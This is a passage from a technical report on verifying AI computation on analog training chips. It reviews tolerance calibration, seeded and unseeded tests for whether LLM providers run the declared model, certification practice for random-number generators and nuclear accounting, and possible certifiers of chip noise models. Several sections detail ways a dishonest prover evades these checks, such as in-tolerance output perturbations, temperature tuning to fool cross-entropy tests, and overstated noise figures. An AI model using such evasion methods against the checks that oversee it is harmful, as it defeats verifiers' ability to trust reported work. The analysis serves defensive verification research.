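The second kind of tolerance comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of NVIDIA GPU and compared each operation's results between every pair of GPUs. They recorded the percentiles of the differences, kept the largest value at each percentile and tripled it as a safety margin. For the two language models they examined, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

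They then attacked their own system by making small changes to the outputs of the operations, all within the tolerance, to push a model towards a wrong answer. Under the worst-case limit, this succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts on BERT-large, an older language model. Under the probabilistic limit, the highest success rate was 2.4%, on the larger Qwen3-8B. Under the measured tolerances, no attack succeeded. None of 1,000 honest runs caused a dispute, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%.

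#### Replacing the theoretical limit

No standard limits the error of an analog memory cell, and normally distributed noise has no maximum. However, a converter's rounding error is at most half a step within its range, and a weight cannot leave the range of its cell. In a ReRamArrayOM cell, that range is about 21 average steps, so it hardly constrains an update of four pulses.

The closest substitute would be a probabilistic limit from the noise model. With a million cells and normal noise, a limit of 6.1 standard deviations per cell gives a 0.1% chance that any cell in an honest update exceeds it. Such a limit could catch a few badly wrong cells but would usually miss a small error spread over all of them. If every cell shifted by one standard deviation in the same direction, the update would still pass about 85% of the time.

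An analog check would therefore depend almost entirely on measured tolerances, with no theoretical limit as a fallback. A safety margin would also give an attacker far more room than it does on a GPU, where typical errors are between 10<sup>−6</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup> and tripling them still allows only a small error. In a sum-of-squares test, tripling the assumed standard deviation would let through a shift of 2.8 standard deviations per weight, or 19% of the intended change in the molecular cells.

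Checking one operation at a time is more promising. If the prover logs the converter readings, the verifier can feed one layer's logged inputs into the simulator and test only that layer's outputs. Noise from earlier layers then doesn't affect the result, and a failure can be traced to a particular array.

Yao and colleagues tested only inference. They expect the method to extend to training, where the two sides would first find the earliest step they dispute. They also expect it to extend to other kinds of accelerator, provided that the parties can re-execute the work and calibrate the tolerances for each new device. For analog chips, both sides would have to accept a simulator in place of re-execution and calibrate every chip individually.

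### How pooling honest hardware weakened a check

Karvonen and colleagues' check for language models relies on the random numbers used to choose each token. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The temperature setting controls the size of the random numbers. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same random numbers, so they choose different tokens only when the top totals are so close that a tiny numerical difference changes which is highest.

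The verifier measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the total for the token the verifier chose. If the verifier's token has a total of 9.40 and the provider's has 9.38, the gap is 0.02, and if they chose the same token, the gap is zero. The verifier averages the gaps over a batch of tokens and compares the result with a threshold. The null hypothesis has no formula, so the threshold comes from a calibration set of honest outputs produced on trusted hardware.

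The deviations they tested included 4-bit quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the declared 16, and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. The scores are areas under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of honest and altered batches. The columns marked "strict" count only thresholds with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

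| Tokens per batch | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, strict | Temperature 1.1 | Temperature 1.1, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.528 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.556 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |

The headline result is an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. The strict score of 0.977 matters more to a verifier who wants few false accusations. On the usual scaling, it means the check caught about 95% of altered batches on average. The check caught almost none of the batches with a changed temperature, judging by their strict score, even with 10,000 tokens.

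The temperature change was hard to detect because the calibration set combined honest runs from H200 GPUs and older A100s. The verifier used an H200. Honest outputs from one A100 set-up matched the verifier's choice 97% of the time, while outputs from an H200 at the wrong temperature matched 99% of the time, so the honest provider looked worse by this measure. When Karvonen and colleagues limited the calibration set to the verifier's own type of GPU and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change reliably.

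Adding a second software package, which matched only 95% of the time, made it hard to detect another deviation, storing the model's working memory at 8-bit precision. The main analysis excluded that package because its legitimate differences were as large as this deviation. The two smaller models showed almost none of these problems, so how much pooling weakened detection depended heavily on the model.

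Of the experimental results, this one gives verifiers the clearest reason to be cautious about relying on a preset. A population null pools chips in the same way, and analog chips of one type differ from each other far more than these GPUs did.

A more specific test, cross-entropy, recovered some of the lost sensitivity. It measures how unlikely the chosen tokens are according to the model, and it detected the temperature change even with the pooled calibration set because a higher temperature produces less likely tokens. A directed test has the same advantage over a sum of squares.

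Karvonen and colleagues also suggest a simpler way to set the threshold. The verifier chooses a small deviation it will tolerate, applies it to a single reference system and flags anything that differs more. For analog training, the verifier could simulate a step with a learning rate that is 1% too high and set the threshold there. The threshold would have a clear meaning, but the verifier would still need to confirm that honest chips stay below it.

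In a check of five public providers of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, three diverged noticeably from the reference. Two of these used an older template for formatting prompts, which probably explained much of the difference. A failed check showed that the provider's set-up differed from the verifier's, but not that anyone had cheated.

### Noise that the verifier cannot replay

An analog prover can share the seed for its pulse trains but not for the response of its cells, so the verifier can only compare that response with a distribution, as it would the output of a language model whose seed it doesn't know.

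In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test for whether a provider is running the model a customer pays for. The customer collects answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets with a kernel test. To set the threshold, the researchers drew both sets from the trusted copy 1,000 times and recorded how much the two sets differed by chance.

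With 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a hidden watermark. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 commercial Llama services and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

The choice of kernel made a large difference. One candidate counted only identical answers as similar. In theory it can detect any difference, but long answers almost never repeat, so a small sample gave it few matches to count. A kernel that counted matching tokens at each position worked best, although it cannot detect some differences. Exact matches are even rarer among analog updates, because two honest updates are practically never identical. *AgentProv* (2026) avoids this problem by applying a kernel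 test to the tools that AI agents select from a short list, where exact matches are common.

An analog verifier also lacks the 250 answers, since each training step produces only one update. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers a more similar case. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the test takes one answer per prompt from the provider and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then ranks the provider's answer among them. If the provider is honest, all ranks are equally likely, so the ranks from many prompts should be spread evenly. An analog verifier could rank one real update from each of many steps among simulated ones, which would combine evidence from steps with completely different expected updates.

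The rank test did not reliably detect 8-bit quantization, which the seeded check detected within a few thousand tokens. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* also leaves open how well the test would work against a provider who understands it and sends risky prompts to the genuine model.

Unseeded tests are also easier to cheat. Karvonen and colleagues took a model with 4-bit weights, whose answers had a slightly high cross-entropy, and lowered its temperature until the average matched the honest model's. Detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, but the seeded check still worked. An analog prover could similarly adjust the amount of artificial noise in a false update until the sum of squares matched the expected value. The verifier would then need other tests that depend on the pattern of the error.

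The verifier does not need seeds if it can see more of the computation. In a second method, Karvonen and colleagues compressed a model's internal values into short fingerprints using random projections, which are random weighted sums. With these fingerprints, they detected 4-bit weights after two tokens. Analog residuals would not compress as well because they contain so much noise. Reducing a million residuals to 10,000 random projections would raise the smallest shift detectable by the sum of squares from 0.088 to about 0.28 standard deviations. The verifier would also have to keep the projections secret until the prover had committed to the update, because the prover could otherwise hide a deviation in directions the projections miss.

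In all these tests, a pass may mean only that the verifier had too little data. In an equivalence test, the verifier instead starts by assuming that the two distributions differ by more than an agreed margin, and a pass requires evidence that they don't. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests for simulators that can produce samples but have no usable formula. These tests suit the more complicated analog algorithms, although their theory assumes many samples from both distributions.

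### Thresholds set against easy alternatives

The last experiment is the most relevant to choosing a threshold. Alimoğlu tested the protocol for chains of language-model calls on HotpotQA, a public set of trivia-style questions. The check converts each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the distance between two answers. Alimoğlu chose a threshold of 0.608 to separate repeated answers to the same question from answers to different questions. The threshold separated them well on new questions, but the check accepted nearly every false answer to the right question, and extra repetitions did not help.

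The distance mostly reflects what a text is about. One false answer reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles but was only 0.115 from a correct answer. Honest repetitions typically differed by 0.088, and the threshold allowed about seven times that much.

The table compares this threshold with two alternatives, each using five repetitions. The second is the best fixed threshold that would have accepted every honest answer, which Alimoğlu could identify only after seeing the results. The third is recalculated for each question from the spread of that question's repetitions.

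| Submitted answer | Original threshold | Best fixed threshold | Threshold per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (accepted) | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| False answer to the right question (rejected) | 2 of 29 | 9 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| False answer aimed at the fixed threshold (rejected) | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| False answer aimed at the threshold per question (rejected) | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

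The per-question threshold needs a good estimate of the normal spread. With three repetitions instead of five, it rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers. An analog verifier can run thousands of simulations, so it would be able to estimate the simulator's spread precisely. More simulations would not show whether that spread matches the chip's.

The evidence is thin because the experiment used one language model, a synthetic three-stage task and a single computer, and the results for honest answers cover only 15 questions. A set-up error can also easily be mistaken for noise. In an early version, the software had picked up settings from the computer it ran on, and two honest answers to the same question came out 0.95 apart. After Alimoğlu fixed the prompt, the false-rejection rate fell from 15.6% to 2.2%.

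Detection rates would differ for analog updates, but a verifier could easily repeat the mistake made in choosing the original threshold. A test calibrated on completely wrong batches might separate them perfectly from honest ones and still miss a batch with one replaced example. Calibration should therefore include the smallest deviations that matter, made by someone who knows the test and is trying to pass it.

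The attackers who knew the per-question rule still failed in 11 of 15 trials, partly because the verifier drew its repetitions only after they had submitted their answers, so they could only estimate the threshold. An analog verifier could gain the same advantage by choosing some of its directed tests at random after the prover has committed to the update.

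## How noise models are certified in other fields

A prover gains from overstating its chip's noise, and regulators in two other fields deal with similar conflicts of interest. Makers of hardware random-number generators want buyers to believe their chips are unpredictable, and the operator of a nuclear plant could hide a theft by overstating measurement error.

### Hardware random-number generators

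Cryptographic keys have to be hard to guess, so many chips contain a circuit that turns physical noise into random bits. The usual measure of how hard an output is to guess is its min-entropy:

H = −log<sub>2</sub>(p<sub>max</sub>)

Here p<sub>max</sub> is the probability of the most likely output. If that probability is 1/4, each output has 2 bits of min-entropy.

The US standard for these noise sources is SP 800-90B, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition is still *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018), and NIST (2025) lists only two corrections to it, both for small numerical errors. The German counterpart is AIS 20/31, from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Version 3.0 of its technical reference appeared in September 2024. The previous version had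 applied since 2011, according to *Overview of AIS 20/31* (Schindler, 2023).

#### Why output tests are not enough

Suppose a chip uses a fixed secret number to encrypt the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on. With a good cipher, the output will pass the standard tests of randomness, but anyone who knows the secret can predict every bit. Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2026), who are staff of both agencies, write in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* that tests of the output alone can disprove a claim about entropy but can't confirm it.

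Both standards therefore require the manufacturer to explain the noise. Under SP 800-90B, the documentation must describe how the source works, where its unpredictability comes from and why its behaviour should not change during normal operation. It must also give the range of temperatures, voltages and other conditions in which the claim holds. The manufacturer may add a noise model, which both standards call a stochastic model, but a technical argument is enough.

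AIS 20/31 requires a stochastic model for every physical noise source, and the evaluation centres on that model. Ideally, the model specifies a set of probability distributions that includes the true one, so the manufacturer doesn't need to know every parameter exactly but must derive a lower limit on the entropy. One common class of generator must supply at least 0.98 bits of min-entropy per output bit, or meet an alternative limit based on average entropy. At 0.98 bits, the more likely value of a bit has a probability of at most 50.7%.

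If each bit repeats the previous one with probability 0.6, half of all bits are still ones in the long run, so a test that counts ones does not detect the dependence. But someone who knows the last bit can guess the next one correctly 60% of the time, so each new bit has 0.74 bits of min-entropy instead of 1. A model that includes the link between neighbouring bits gives the correct figure.

#### Raw samples and restarts

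Under SP 800-90B, the testing laboratory needs at least a million raw samples, taken before the chip processes them. Many chips pass their noise through a hash function, which can make even very poor noise look random.

The laboratory calculates the entropy from these samples and takes the lower of that result and the manufacturer's own estimate. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by claiming more entropy than the data support, and favorable data can't raise the figure above what the manufacturer has justified.

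A single long recording can still be misleading, because a source might start from nearly the same state each time it is switched on, so that each run looks random but resembles all the others. To detect this, the manufacturer restarts the source 1,000 times and records 1,000 samples after each restart. The laboratory puts the results in a square table and estimates the entropy twice, once along the rows and once down the columns. The source fails if either estimate is less than half the initial one. Otherwise, the lowest of the three estimates becomes its certified entropy.

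The rules allow either the laboratory or the manufacturer to collect the samples. The manufacturer can do so in front of a witness from the laboratory, or alone beforehand if it signs a statement that it followed the specified procedure.

#### Tests that run inside the chip

The laboratory examines the source once, but noise circuits can fail later because of ageing, heat or manufacturing defects. SP 800-90B therefore requires health tests, which run when the chip starts and continuously while it operates. One of the two approved continuous tests raises an alarm if the same value appears C times in a row:

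C = 1 + ⌈−log<sub>2</sub>(α) / H⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the false-alarm rate. For a source with 2 bits per sample and α = 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in a million, C is 11.

The standard recommends a false-alarm rate between 2<sup>−20</sup> and 2<sup>−40</sup>. The right choice depends on how fast the source produces samples. A source that produces a million samples a second could raise a false alarm about once a second at 2<sup>−20</sup>, but only about once every 13 days at 2<sup>−40</sup>.

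Such a low rate leaves this test with little power. Sönmez Turan and colleagues describe a source certified at 8 bits per sample that deteriorates to 4 bits. With a limit of six repetitions, the test would need about a million samples to detect the change. The other approved test, which counts how often one value appears in a window of 512 samples, is much better at detecting this fault. For an 8-bit source, the limit is 13 at a false-alarm rate of 2<sup>−20</sup>. If the faulty source produces only 16 values, all equally likely, the count averages about 33, so the first window would almost certainly raise an alarm.

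Manufacturers may replace the approved tests with their own, but the replacements must meet a minimum statistical power as well as a false-alarm rate. If one value becomes as likely as it would be with half the certified entropy, the replacement must detect the change at least half the time within 50,000 samples. Under AIS 20/31, which has no approved tests, the manufacturer must show that its continuous test suits its own stochastic model, and should base its test for total failure on an analysis of how the circuit could break.

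In both countries, an accredited laboratory writes a report and a government body decides. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run that body in the US programme. In Germany, BSI or another certification authority checks the report and can demand more evidence before issuing a certificate.

### Certified generators that failed

In 2012, researchers downloaded more than two million encryption keys that Taiwan's national identity cards had generated. Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013) explain in *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* how they broke 184 of them. Each key is the product of two large prime numbers that must stay secret. If two keys share a prime, a quick calculation reveals it. One prime appeared in 46 keys, and it was the prime a card would produce if its random-number generator returned only zeros.

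Searching for shared primes broke only 103 of the keys. The researchers then worked out the pattern of the fault and predicted which other primes a faulty card might produce. They used these predictions to break 81 more keys, all of which would have passed any check for duplicates.

BSI had certified the chip after tests by T-Systems, and NIST and its Canadian partner had certified the card after tests by DOMUS, an accredited laboratory. According to SmartFacts' *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, the researchers' own account of the failure, the certifiers appear to have tested only a few chips in a limited range of conditions. The card's software also had a mode that skipped the run-time checks. The certificate applied only when the checks were on, but Taiwan's certificate authority estimates that about 10,000 cards went into use with them off because of human error.

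As outsiders, the researchers could only infer what the certifiers had examined, but the broken keys prove that the generators failed. Taiwan began using these cards in 2006 or 2007, long before the current versions of both standards. But stricter technical requirements would not have stopped someone from deploying the cards in the wrong mode.

The signal that indicates a fault can also be wrong. In October 2025, AMD disclosed that a random-number instruction on its Zen 5 processors could return zero too often while indicating success. The first public report came through the Linux kernel mailing list, not from AMD.

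Strict rules can also reject good noise sources. The testing company UL (2019) objected that some requirements of SP 800-90B would exclude almost all commercial noise sources. Hill's *Care and Feeding of the SP800-90B Statistical Tests* criticises the requirement that a source have the same entropy rate in all environmental conditions. Hill also reports that good sources fail one of the restart checks more often than they should.

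This check looks for the most frequent value in each of the 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and under the national standard it should reject a sound source 1% of the time. A likely reason for the extra failures is that the calculation allows for the 2,000 rows and columns but not for the number of different values. A perfect source with 256 equally likely values has 256 chances in every row to produce an unusually high count. It fails about 80% of the time if the laboratory estimates its entropy at the full 8 bits, and about a third of the time if the estimate is 7.9 bits.

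### Nuclear material accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert declared nuclear material to weapons. Plant operators measure the material that enters, leaves and remains, and their governments report the results. The IAEA then calculates the material unaccounted for:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

With perfect measurements and no losses, the result would be zero. Real measurements have errors, so MUF scatters around zero even when a plant has diverted nothing. The IAEA has to decide whether the difference is too large for measurement error to explain, which depends on how much error it accepts as normal.

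In nuclear safeguards, the reference for individual measurements is the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). For each type of instrument and material, it gives the error that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should be able to achieve under normal conditions. These targets are not legal limits. Each entry separates random error, which differs from one measurement to the next, from systematic error, which affects a whole series of measurements in the same way.

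#### How a larger accepted error hides a loss

Suppose a plant ships 2,000 kilograms of dissolved plutonium a year, in 200 tanks holding 10 kilograms each, and only the volume measurement for each tank is uncertain. The IAEA lists errors for such tanks as low as 0.05% random and 0.1% systematic, which a new, large plant can achieve with careful calibration. Another entry lists errors of 0.3% random and 0.2% systematic.

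With the smaller errors, the random part adds up to 0.07 kilograms (0.05% of 10 kilograms, times √200), and the systematic part adds up to 2 kilograms (0.1% of 2,000 kilograms). Random errors mostly cancel over many tanks, so the systematic error accounts for nearly all the uncertainty.

The table shows the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough plutonium for one bomb. The false-alarm rate is 5%, so the alarm threshold is 1.645 standard deviations. The last row is hypothetical.

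| Random and systematic error | Standard deviation of MUF | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% and 0.1% | 2.0 kg | 3.3 kg | 99% |
| 0.3% and 0.2% | 4.0 kg | 6.6 kg | 63% |
| 0.3% and 0.4% | 8.0 kg | 13.2 kg | 26% |

These chances assume that the accepted error is the real one. An operator benefits even more by measuring as precisely as in the first row while persuading the IAEA to accept the errors in the last row. The threshold then rises to 13.2 kilograms while the real scatter stays at 2 kilograms, so the chance of detecting the loss falls from 99% to about 0.5%.

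#### Comparing operators with inspectors

A dishonest operator can also falsify the records. The operator could hide the missing 8 kilograms by overstating the plutonium in every shipped tank by 0.4%, which would bring the MUF back to zero. Inspectors guard against this by measuring some of the material themselves and comparing their results with the declared values.

Suppose the inspectors measure 50 of the 200 tanks, and both they and the operator have random errors of 0.3% and systematic errors of 0.2%. The average difference between the operator's and inspectors' measurements then has a standard deviation of 0.29%, and the inspectors would detect the falsification about 40% of the time. Measuring all 200 tanks would raise this only to 41%, because systematic errors don't shrink with more measurements. If random errors were 0.05% and systematic errors 0.1%, the inspectors would detect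 it 88% of the time by measuring 50 tanks.

The comparison can miss an error that both sides share. If they calibrate their instruments against the same faulty reference, their results will agree but be wrong.

#### Who sets the target values

The paired measurements also provide the data for the error model. The IAEA has collected them for more than 30 years, and its analysts use them to estimate the random and systematic error of each method. Specialists from national authorities, safeguards laboratories and nuclear plants then review the estimates and agree on the final values. Where there are too few pairs, the specialists can propose provisional values based on experiments or technical judgement.

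Plant operators help set the standard for their own measurements. The IAEA limits their influence by starting from data that include its inspectors' results, but this protection is weaker for the provisional values.

During the 2010 revision, participants argued about how to calculate uncertainty. Many laboratories add up the errors from known causes, as the internationally accepted *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* recommends. The IAEA starts from the observed differences between operators' and inspectors' measurements, which also reflect causes that nobody has identified. They later agreed that the methods are complementary. If the observed error is larger than the total from known causes, the laboratory's model is probably missing a source of error.

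The IAEA first published target values in 1993 and revised them in 2000, 2010 and 2022. At the last review, the participants proposed replacing the ten-year cycle with continuous updates. In the 1970s, the IAEA also set limits on the total error of a plant's material balance. It has never revised these limits, although it says they can still serve as overall criteria. They reflect what plants could achieve at the time. If measurements have improved since then, the limits allow more error than necessary, which makes losses harder to detect.

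### Ordinary laboratory accreditation

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. A national accreditation body assesses whether a laboratory has competent staff, suitable methods and calibrated instruments, and whether it can estimate its own measurement uncertainty. Laboratories also compare results with each other, for example by measuring the same sample. The US programme for random-number generators accepts tests only from laboratories accredited under this standard.

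| | Random-number generators | Nuclear accounting | ISO/IEC 17025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the noise or error model | The manufacturer | IAEA analysts, with outside specialists | The laboratory |
| Who measures | The manufacturer or a testing laboratory | The operator, with inspectors checking a sample | The laboratory |
| Who approves | A government certification body | The IAEA, after the specialists agree | A national accreditation body |
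| How often it is renewed | US standard unchanged since 2018; German reference revised in 2011 and 2024 | About every ten years so far | Regular reassessment, normally within five years |

In ordinary accreditation, the assessor mainly has to establish that a laboratory is competent and impartial, because the laboratory usually has no stake in the result, such as whether drinking water is clean. A chip maker or plant operator may be competent and still gain from a wrong figure, so the other two systems also check the claim itself, for example through raw samples from the chip or independent measurements by inspectors.

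Accreditation also covers a laboratory's work, not how the products it tests behave later. SmartFacts describes DOMUS as accredited when it tested the Taiwanese card, but accreditation gave DOMUS no control over how the government set up the cards. Of the three systems, only the one for random-number generators requires the device to keep testing its own noise after leaving the laboratory.

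## Who could certify the noise model of an analog chip

Nobody yet certifies the noise models of analog training chips. The researchers and companies that develop the devices write these models for design work. IBM warns users that its kit is still in beta and distributes it under the MIT licence. *The MIT License*, published by the Open Source Initiative, provides software "as is", with no warranty that it is fit for any particular purpose.

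Free software usually carries a disclaimer like this, so the disclaimer doesn't suggest that the presets are poor. But if an honest prover fails a check because a preset is wrong, nobody is accountable for the error. The licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so a prover and a verifier could freeze one version and maintain it together. They could also replace the presets using the fitting tool that IBM (2023) added to the kit.

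One advantage of the existing presets as evidence is that researchers made the underlying measurements for other purposes, so they had no reason to exaggerate the noise. If anything, they may have preferred to publish results from their better devices. However, a preset describes a type of device, and a verifier needs to know about particular chips.

### Test methods without a certifier

Standards bodies have started to agree on how to measure the cells. The International Electrotechnical Commission has a protocol, *Nanomanufacturing* (2023), for measuring how the resistance of metal-oxide cells changes and fluctuates. It is also preparing a series of test methods for memristors, a general name for cells whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them.

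One draft in the series, IEC's *Semiconductor devices* (2025), covers the asymmetry between upward and downward conductance steps. The tester sends repeated series of pulses in both directions to several devices and records the conductance after every pulse. This gives a figure for the asymmetry and its variation from cycle to cycle and from device to device. These variations describe the asymmetry over a whole series of pulses, but a verifier needs the scatter of single steps, which a laboratory could calculate from the same recordings.

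The draft allows test temperatures from −10 to 40 °C, a wide range for a verifier, since a shared change of only 0.07% in the step size can spoil a directed test. The draft covers only cells with two terminals, while electrochemical cells, which trained the best simulated models, usually have three. Voting on the draft closed in November 2025, and publication is listed for April 2027. A part on whole arrays is at an earlier stage. ISS's *Semiconductor devices* (2026), an entry in Serbia's standards register, lists it as a new project approved in March 2026.

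Even a finished standard would not supply a certifier, because IEC leaves it to independent bodies to attest that products conform to its standards. In *Neuromorphic computing based on new devices*, a German group (Beyer, Bolzani Pöhls and colleagues, 2024) sets out criteria intended as the basis for a test centre and for certifying assemblies of memristive devices. The contributors come mainly from chip makers, universities and research institutes, and their specification is not a formal German standard.

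They aim to help buyers compare speed, accuracy and energy use. They argue that characterizing a single device matters little for this, because buyers need to know how the whole system performs. For a verifier of training updates, device characterization matters more than system performance. The specification sorts devices into classes by properties such as write time and number of states, but gives no classes for cycle-to-cycle or device-to-device variation. It also leaves security to a later addendum.

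National measurement institutes have more relevant experience. *Developing the neuromorphic computer chips of the future*, by EURAMET, the association of European measurement institutes, reports that laboratories with different instruments, materials or resolutions have obtained different results from memristors. *A quantum resistance memristor for an intrinsically traceable International System of Units* (Milano, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from the same research project, describes a comparison between three national institutes and three other laboratories. All six followed one protocol to set memristors to two conductance levels fixed by quantum physics.

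The six sets of results agreed within their uncertainties. The averages were 3.8% below the theoretical value for the first level and 0.6% above it for the second. Their uncertainties were about 4.5% and 2.5%, mostly because the devices settled slightly differently each time. The comparison shows that rival laboratories could agree on measurements of such devices, but a test for a changed learning rate would need much finer precision, about 0.007%. Averaging over a million cells would reduce random error, but not any error that all the measurements share.

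Larger samples are also becoming practical. NIST's *Integrated Testbeds for Advanced Metrology* describes test arrays that hold up to 20,000 devices and can address many of them in parallel. Measuring 20,000 devices would give the spread between them to within about 0.5%, compared with 13% for the 32 devices that IBM's newest resistive-memory model is based on. NIST offers this as a research programme and does not certify chips.

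### What a certificate would have to contain

A certificate for this purpose would have to describe a chip under the conditions in which it trains.

| Entry | Content | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Type, design revision and serial number | Cells differ even between chips of the same type |
| Training method | Algorithm, pulse shape and firmware version | These determine which pulses reach a cell and what they do |
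| Operating range | Temperature, voltage, pulses per update, and time between the last pulse and the reading | Noise and drift depend on all of them |
| Parameters | Step size, bounds, write noise and read noise, with uncertainties, and a list of faulty cells | They define the expected result and its scatter |
| Software | Simulator version, device model and every setting | Default values change between releases |
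| Expiry | A date and a maximum number of pulses per cell | Cells age with time and use |
| Detection limit | Smallest detectable deviation for each agreed test, with its false-alarm rate and power | It shows how much a pass is worth |

The uncertainties should separate errors that all cells share from errors that differ between cells, because the two affect a directed test differently. For a chip with 64 million weights, a file with four 16-bit parameters per weight would take up about 500 megabytes. The parties could put a fingerprint of the file on the certificate and store the file separately.

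The detection limit follows from the other entries. Take the example of a million molecular memory cells, where each update is about 15 times the noise. If the certificate gives the average step with a relative standard uncertainty *s*, the smallest uniform increase in the updates that the test can reliably detect is

5.42 · √(s² + (1/15,000)²)

The first term is the calibration error, which averaging does not reduce. The second is the random noise in the update, averaged over all the cells.

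| Uncertainty of the average step | Smallest detectable increase |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.04% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5.4% |

When the uncertainty is 0.1% or more, the limit is about five times the uncertainty. Checking more weights or training steps would hardly lower the limit, because the same calibration error affects every check. A verifier who wants to detect a 1% increase should therefore refuse a certificate with an uncertainty above about 0.18%.

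### Four possible certifiers

| Candidate | Knowledge | Access | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Device physics, pulse circuits and factory test data | Every chip before sale, few afterwards | Low noise figures help sales, but an ally of the prover benefits from high ones |
| Prover, who operates the chip | Full operating history | Continuous | Overstate the noise |
| Verifier, who inspects it | Its own measurements and whatever the others disclose | Whatever the agreement allows | Understate the noise, within limits |
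| Independent laboratory | Measurement expertise, but few design details | Chips that the parties submit or inspectors select | Protect its reputation and keep its customers |

If the certificate overstates the noise's standard deviation by a factor of *k*, a prover can add a deviation of √(k² − 1) true standard deviations to every weight, and the total scatter will still match the certificate. Overstating the noise by 2% allows a deviation of 0.20 standard deviations, and overstating it by 50% allows 1.12. In the molecular cells, these deviations are 1.3% and 7.4% of the intended change.

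Directed tests are much less sensitive to the noise level, so a prover who expects them would try to inflate the uncertainty of the average step instead. This is harder to recognize as dishonest, because a cautious engineer might also state a wide uncertainty.

A verifier has two reasons to prefer a low noise figure. A low figure tightens the limit for acceptance, which catches smaller deviations. It also causes more failures, each of which may justify a request for more information. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on steps for disclosing more after an unexplained mismatch. A verifier who wanted to learn a rival's secrets could exploit such a procedure by provoking mismatches.

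But too many false alarms would also hurt the verifier. Cankaya warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation. Excusing too many faults is also dangerous, because a prover who can plausibly blame every anomaly on a malfunction has less reason to fear detection. A verifier who wants the agreement to last therefore has some interest in an accurate noise figure. The prover has less reason to correct an overstated figure, since a generous limit protects provers whether or not they cheat.

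The chip maker knows the most about the noise but may not be independent of the prover. In Cankaya's worst case, a government and all its domestic companies work together to deceive the other side. A certificate from a domestic chip maker would then be no more trustworthy than one from the prover. In a commercial dispute between a customer and a cloud company, a chip maker with no stake in the result would be a more credible source.

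An independent laboratory has the weakest motive to misstate the chip's noise, but it depends on others for chips and design information. If the maker pays for the tests, the laboratory also has a reason to keep the maker satisfied. The most credible arrangement would have the maker supply the design data, the verifier choose the chips, and the laboratory measure them with both sides watching. The prover could then challenge the result.

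### Settling disputes with paired measurements

If each chip has its own certificate, the verifier can choose some chips at random and repeat the measurements. With 100 test pulses on each of a million cells on one chip, the verifier could estimate the scatter to within about 0.007%, so a 10% overstatement would be obvious as long as both sides measured the same way. If the prover had falsified one certificate in ten, checking 29 random chips would give a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

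Small disagreements are harder to settle because they could come from the instruments. Milano and colleagues describe how laboratories trace resistance measurements to a common standard. The best standards are accurate to parts in a billion and precision multimeters to parts in a million, while a hand-held meter may be off by 1%. If the verifier's instrument read 1% higher than the prover's converters, every step would look 1% too large, and honest updates would fail the test for a higher learning rate. Both sides would therefore need to calibrate their equipment against the same reference before comparing chips.

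The prover and verifier could also swap equipment. Suppose the prover measures a scatter of 110 on a chip and the verifier measures 100, and each then repeats the measurement with the other's equipment. If the higher figure stays with one set of equipment, the difference comes from the equipment. If the figure keeps falling from one measurement to the next regardless of the equipment, the chip is changing. Reading the chip can contribute to this change. *The show must go on* (2025) lists "read-disturb", in which reading a cell alters its state, among the weaknesses of resistive memory. The order of the measurements should therefore vary at random between chips.

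If the disagreement persists, a third laboratory could measure the same chips. Until it reports, the parties could treat as inconclusive any update that passes under one side's noise model and fails under the other's. As in nuclear accounting, comparing measurements cannot reveal an error that both sides share.

### Keeping a certificate valid

Because cells differ, every chip needs its own calibration. The TetraMem processor stores up to 64 million weights, so a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, would fill about 2,700 of them. If each chip needed an hour of calibration every month, four test stations would have to run almost day and night, though each chip would lose only 0.14% of its working time. Cankaya suggests that verification equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Calibration might meet that target, but nobody has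 published how long it takes for a chip of this size.

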